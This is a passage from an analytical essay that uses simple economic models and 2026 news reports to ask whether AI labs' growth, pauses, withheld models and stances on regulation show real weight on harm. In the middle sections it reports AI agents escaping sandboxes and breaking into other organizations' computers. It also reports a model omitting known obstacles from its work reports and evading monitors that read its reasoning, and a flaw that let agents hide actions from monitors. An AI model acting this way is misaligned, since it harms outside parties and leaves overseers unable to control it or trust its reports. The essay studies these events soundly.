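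Anthropic's additional safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and other shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, which would give it a majority, but it needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to International Business Times, if the company that holds the founders' votes has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special voting power ends. Outsiders can't enforce the trust's duties. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Anthropic describes an agreement that the company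 can enforce, as can groups of shareholders that have owned enough of the company for long enough.

The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from more sales, as a windfall clause would, but it does not restrain competitors.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to the change on several conditions. One is that directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. In the mixed objective, profit therefore has zero weight in those decisions. The condition does not settle how directors should weigh benefits against harms, because the mission includes both.

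According to *Fortune* (2026), Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School argues that the restructuring leaves the underlying problem unsolved. He and Idan Reiter study for-profit companies that gave someone the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. *Fortune* counts only three, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that one failed and another has already been through one crisis. Three cases are too few to say much about Anthropic's chances. Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

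## What AI labs' conduct shows

Mission statements don't show how much a lab values benefits relative to harms, but its decisions may give some indication. The table shows what a lab would do under each objective if nothing else influenced it. The last column is the least certain because it rests on a guess about which rules would suit each kind of firm.

| Objective | Prices and free access | Pace of releases | Safety spending | Withheld models and features | Rules it would support |
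|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing | Whatever earns most over time | As fast as pays | Enough to keep customers and avoid lawsuits | Only when a release would cost more than it earns | Rules that hurt rivals more, or limit everyone's output |
| Benefit-valuing | Lower prices, free access even for people who will never pay | Faster | Little extra | Rarely | Subsidies, few limits |
| Harm-internalizing, by contraction | Higher prices, less free access | Slower | Little extra | Often, even without an incident | Limits and charges that also apply to itself |
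| Harm-internalizing, by abatement | About the same | About the same | Much higher | Dangerous features more than whole models | Safety standards |
| Threshold rule | Like a profit-maximizer's | Normal, then a sudden stop | Rises near the threshold | Until safeguards are ready | The same threshold for rivals |

Price cuts alone are weak evidence of a lab's objective. If the production cost in the duopoly falls from 8 dollars to 5 for both firms, the price falls from 12 dollars to 10 even though neither firm has a mission, and their margins rise from 4 dollars to 5. A thin margin is the sign of a benefit-valuing firm, but outsiders rarely know what it costs a lab to serve a customer.

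Free access is just as ambiguous as evidence of what a lab values. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models to speed up science. A lab that values benefits would do this, but a profit-maximizing lab might too, because researchers teach students who will later choose an AI service at work. GSK's cheap medicines likewise had both a social and a commercial purpose.

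It is also hard to tell abatement from contraction. In the pollution model, a firm could clean up without selling less, but a lab's safety work uses the same staff and computers as its work on new models. OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it watches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a lab with a fixed number of computers monitored all its activity with the same 20% overhead, it would get five sixths as much work out of them.

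### Growth in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded quickly. By August 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion. Anthropic's initial public offering in November then raised $81 billion, the most on record.

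OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on November 17, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for AI self-improvement.

The pace of research inside the labs matters more for the risk of losing control of AI than the number of releases. At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed much of the speedup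 came from AI helping with the work.

The growth is mainly evidence against either lab being a harm-internalizing firm that reduces harm by contracting, at least one that gives harm a large weight. A profit-maximizing lab and a benefit-valuing one would both have grown in such a market.

### Pauses and withheld models

The same two labs also paused several times after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions or got into other organizations' computers without permission.

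| Date in 2026 | Lab | What it stopped or withheld | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Products and smaller runs continued; the largest run went ahead on August 28 |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Releases continued |
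| September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber features, except for a small group | Customers got the rest of the model |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed on October 1 |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Pretraining due to start in January |

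OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that its August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." It restarted the largest run at the end of the month, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Still, the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

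OpenAI also withheld some features and models. It limited Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the model's unauthorized behavior.

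OpenAI seems to have followed a threshold rule. It stopped when it found a problem, added safeguards and then resumed work. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard." But a threshold rule should stop a lab before something goes wrong, and the August and September pauses both came after an incident.

It is also unclear how high OpenAI sets the bar. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. If OpenAI only requires a new model to behave about as well as the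 last one, that won't stop total risk from rising as models become more capable and more widely used.

Anthropic's November delay differs because no incident caused it. Amodei says the company decided that the next generation of models required better alignment (making a model's behavior fit human intentions and values) and security than it had at the time. Anthropic thus raised its own threshold, then stopped because it fell short. A lab with a fixed threshold would not do that, but a lab might if it had become more worried about harm or had learned that the danger was greater.

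Anthropic is also putting more resources into abatement. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Many of the staff being moved would otherwise have built more capable models, so the move also slows development.

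Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to help develop later models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait doesn't apply to safety work. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on Anthropic keeping them.

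Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the lab would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did the year before, even if it halted completely for six weeks. The delay also set Anthropic back less against OpenAI, its main American rival, because OpenAI had lost several weeks of training too.

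Withholding a finished model from the public is an even weaker sign of restraint. It lowers the risk from use, but the lab can still use the model to develop the next one, which raises the risk from capability. Employees of both labs have discussed keeping some future models permanently in-house, according to Exame. Anthropic said this would not eliminate the risks.

### Labs without the same mission

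If ordinary companies hold back in the same way, restraint alone can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic gives weight to harm. Meta and Google are the obvious comparisons because neither is a public benefit corporation and both had incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini during cybersecurity tests.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. A company interested only in profit could take both positions, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers is bad for business, while a general slowdown would limit what Meta can sell.

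Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins in September, four months after they happened and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September the company was seeing early signs of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Anthropic introduced its waiting period to slow this process.

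Meta's delay suggests ordinary business reasons can explain some of the restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's releases suggest OpenAI and Anthropic may have gone further than competition required. The difference in restraint between labs with and without a mission is more informative than either group's total restraint, but we can't estimate that difference well from four companies with different products and incidents.

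Elon Musk, who runs xAI, puts the chance of annihilation at 20%, in the same range as Amodei's estimate. If xAI and Anthropic behave differently, their leaders' stated beliefs about the danger can't be the whole reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that xAI or Meta could easily game a legal requirement to assess risks, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could too. His concern is also a reason not to judge any lab by the risk reports it publishes.

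### Asking for regulation

In the duopoly, whether a lab acts against its own interest by asking the government to restrict it depends on the kind of restriction. Suppose a regulator wants each of the two profit-maximizers to sell 3 units instead of 4. It could cap their output or charge them 3 dollars per unit.

| Rule for both firms | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 |
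| A cap of 3 units | 3 | 18 |
| A charge of 3 dollars per unit | 3 | 9 |

A cap and a charge protect outsiders equally well, but the cap makes the firms richer and the charge makes them poorer. Support for a joint slowdown, which works like a cap, is therefore weak evidence that a lab cares about harm.

Amodei has proposed something like each rule. He wants Congress to require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop its successors, which is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. A lab that counts total harm would want a stricter rule for everyone than for itself alone, because a rule that binds rivals prevents displacement. But a lab that cares only about profit might want the same rule because it fears losing its lead.

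He also argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that new laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm caused by their carelessness. Liability works more like the charge in the table, so this is better evidence of concern for outsiders. It is still not conclusive, because a lab may expect to pay less than its rivals and so gain from liability. If one firm in the duopoly faced a charge of 1 dollar and the other a charge of 3, the first firm's profit would rise from 16 dollars to about 18.80.

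Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules written for labs with large legal teams help incumbents keep new competitors out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the objection for firms that never try to compete at the frontier, but it still applies to a firm that grows large enough to try.

### Other reasons to hold back

The simplest alternative explanation is liability. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of them that suffered damage might sue, so a profit-maximizing firm would try to stop its agents from breaking into computers.

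Liability gives a lab much less reason to prevent a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses *judgment-proof* firms, which don't own enough to pay for the harm they might do. If an AI disaster killed 1% of Americans, the loss would be $34 trillion at the value US agencies put on a life. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion in late November, so even if a court took everything, the company would pay for less than 4% of the harm. In the mixed objective, that amounts to an α below 0.04.

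Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also finds that market forces add to liability pressure mainly when a product harms its own customers. Restraint is therefore more revealing when the danger is to people who aren't the lab's customers, and even more so when nobody could sue yet. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example because it addresses a danger that has had no victims so far.

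A second explanation is *reputation*, which can help a lab recruit. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If safety attracts good staff, a lab may adopt it for profit, like the firms in Breton and colleagues' model whose customers pay more for a social aim.

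Restraint improves a lab's reputation only if others can see it. Telling whether a lab is protecting its reputation or cares about outsiders would therefore require knowing what it does unobserved, which outside evaluators with enough access could find out. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Mowshowitz says the labs have not kept their promise to give evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

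*Investigations* produce a similar motive, but with different timing. A lab that pauses to satisfy investigators would be likely to relax when their attention moves elsewhere, whereas one that follows its own safety standard would be likely to wait for its tests to improve. OpenAI says it resumed training on October 1 after fixing the flaws its agents had found, which fits a lab following its own standard. An outsider would need the test results from before and after the fixes to check this.

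A lab may also hold back a model because it is short of computers. Anthropic had both cost and danger as reasons to hold back its Mythos model earlier in 2026. It said the model was very expensive to serve and that the company was working to make it more efficient before any general release, according to a passage quoted in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*.

The November delay has raised the same suspicion. In a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Records of what the computers did from November to January would be better evidence. Anthropic gave up little if it kept using them to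 improve capabilities at the usual rate, but it made a real sacrifice if it used them for safety research or left them idle.

The last explanation is the *share sale*. A company about to sell shares wants to avoid a scandal but also wants to show investors rapid growth, so the sale could make it more or less cautious. Exame's account of Anthropic's delay appeared on November 24, five days after the company's shares began trading. Amodei's essay followed on November 30, so the company didn't use it to attract buyers for the offering. OpenAI's pauses came while it was preparing to sell shares, so reassuring investors is a more plausible motive there. If that was the motive, OpenAI's standards should loosen after the sale.

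These explanations are all compatible with a real concern for harm, and several could apply to the same lab at once. But they make it impossible to infer α from the length of a pause.

### A race played for money

Competition could also make a lab less careful than its objective implies. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

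Unsafe choices created a risk of losing everything. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who does the same earns 59 units on average. A player who always plays unsafe earns about 109 units if the maximum risk is 10%, 49 if it is 60% and 12 if it is 90%.

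Participants often chose unsafe development even at 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of their attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people copied risk-taking. When the race was level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. When both had just played safe, each step of a lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

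The second result, which gives the paper its title, is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that leaves out each participant's first choice. For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect is reversed, and a lead slightly raises the odds of another unsafe choice. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions failed, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

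The experiment also can't show how a lab with a mission would behave. The risk fell only on the participant who took it, so there were no outsiders to care about. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. Still, the finding that people copy an opponent's risks is relevant to Anthropic's claim that it lowers the overall danger by taking part in the race.

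A commenter on the November delay defended that claim with invented numbers. Suppose AI goes well with 80% probability if Anthropic gets there first and with 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its presence raises the overall probability from 60% to about 67%. But if its presence makes every lab hurry, and hurrying lowers the probability that AI goes well by more than 7 percentage points whichever lab is first, the world would be safer without Anthropic. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism without numbers, arguing that Anthropic's race to the top also draws others into a race to build superintelligence.

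### Paying for the next model

A lab also needs money for its next model, and this need can act like the break-even constraint on a mission-driven firm. The constraint is harder to meet when a firm's mission reduces its output. In the duopoly with 6 dollars of harm per unit, the harm-internalizing firm with α at one half earned 10 dollars before fixed costs, while the benefit-valuing firm with β at one half earned 17.28 dollars.

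If each firm has to cover a fixed cost of 12 dollars, the benefit-valuing firm can carry on as before, but the harm-internalizing firm has to lower α to about 0.37. At 16 dollars, the harm-internalizing firm cannot put any weight on harm, while the benefit-valuing firm still doesn't have to change. An industry with expensive research may therefore end up with missions that favor expansion, even if its founders cared as much about harm as about benefits.

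Selling shares eases the constraint for a while. The $81 billion Anthropic raised is more than a year of revenue at its August pace, so a six-week delay was unlikely to threaten its survival. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests investors didn't mind it, but one day's rise is weak evidence. Other news may have moved the shares, and their price had already swung widely. The company's market value had reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then fallen to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

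Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks of delay that Anthropic counts harms, especially if Google had moved ahead by then and Anthropic's investors had begun to complain.
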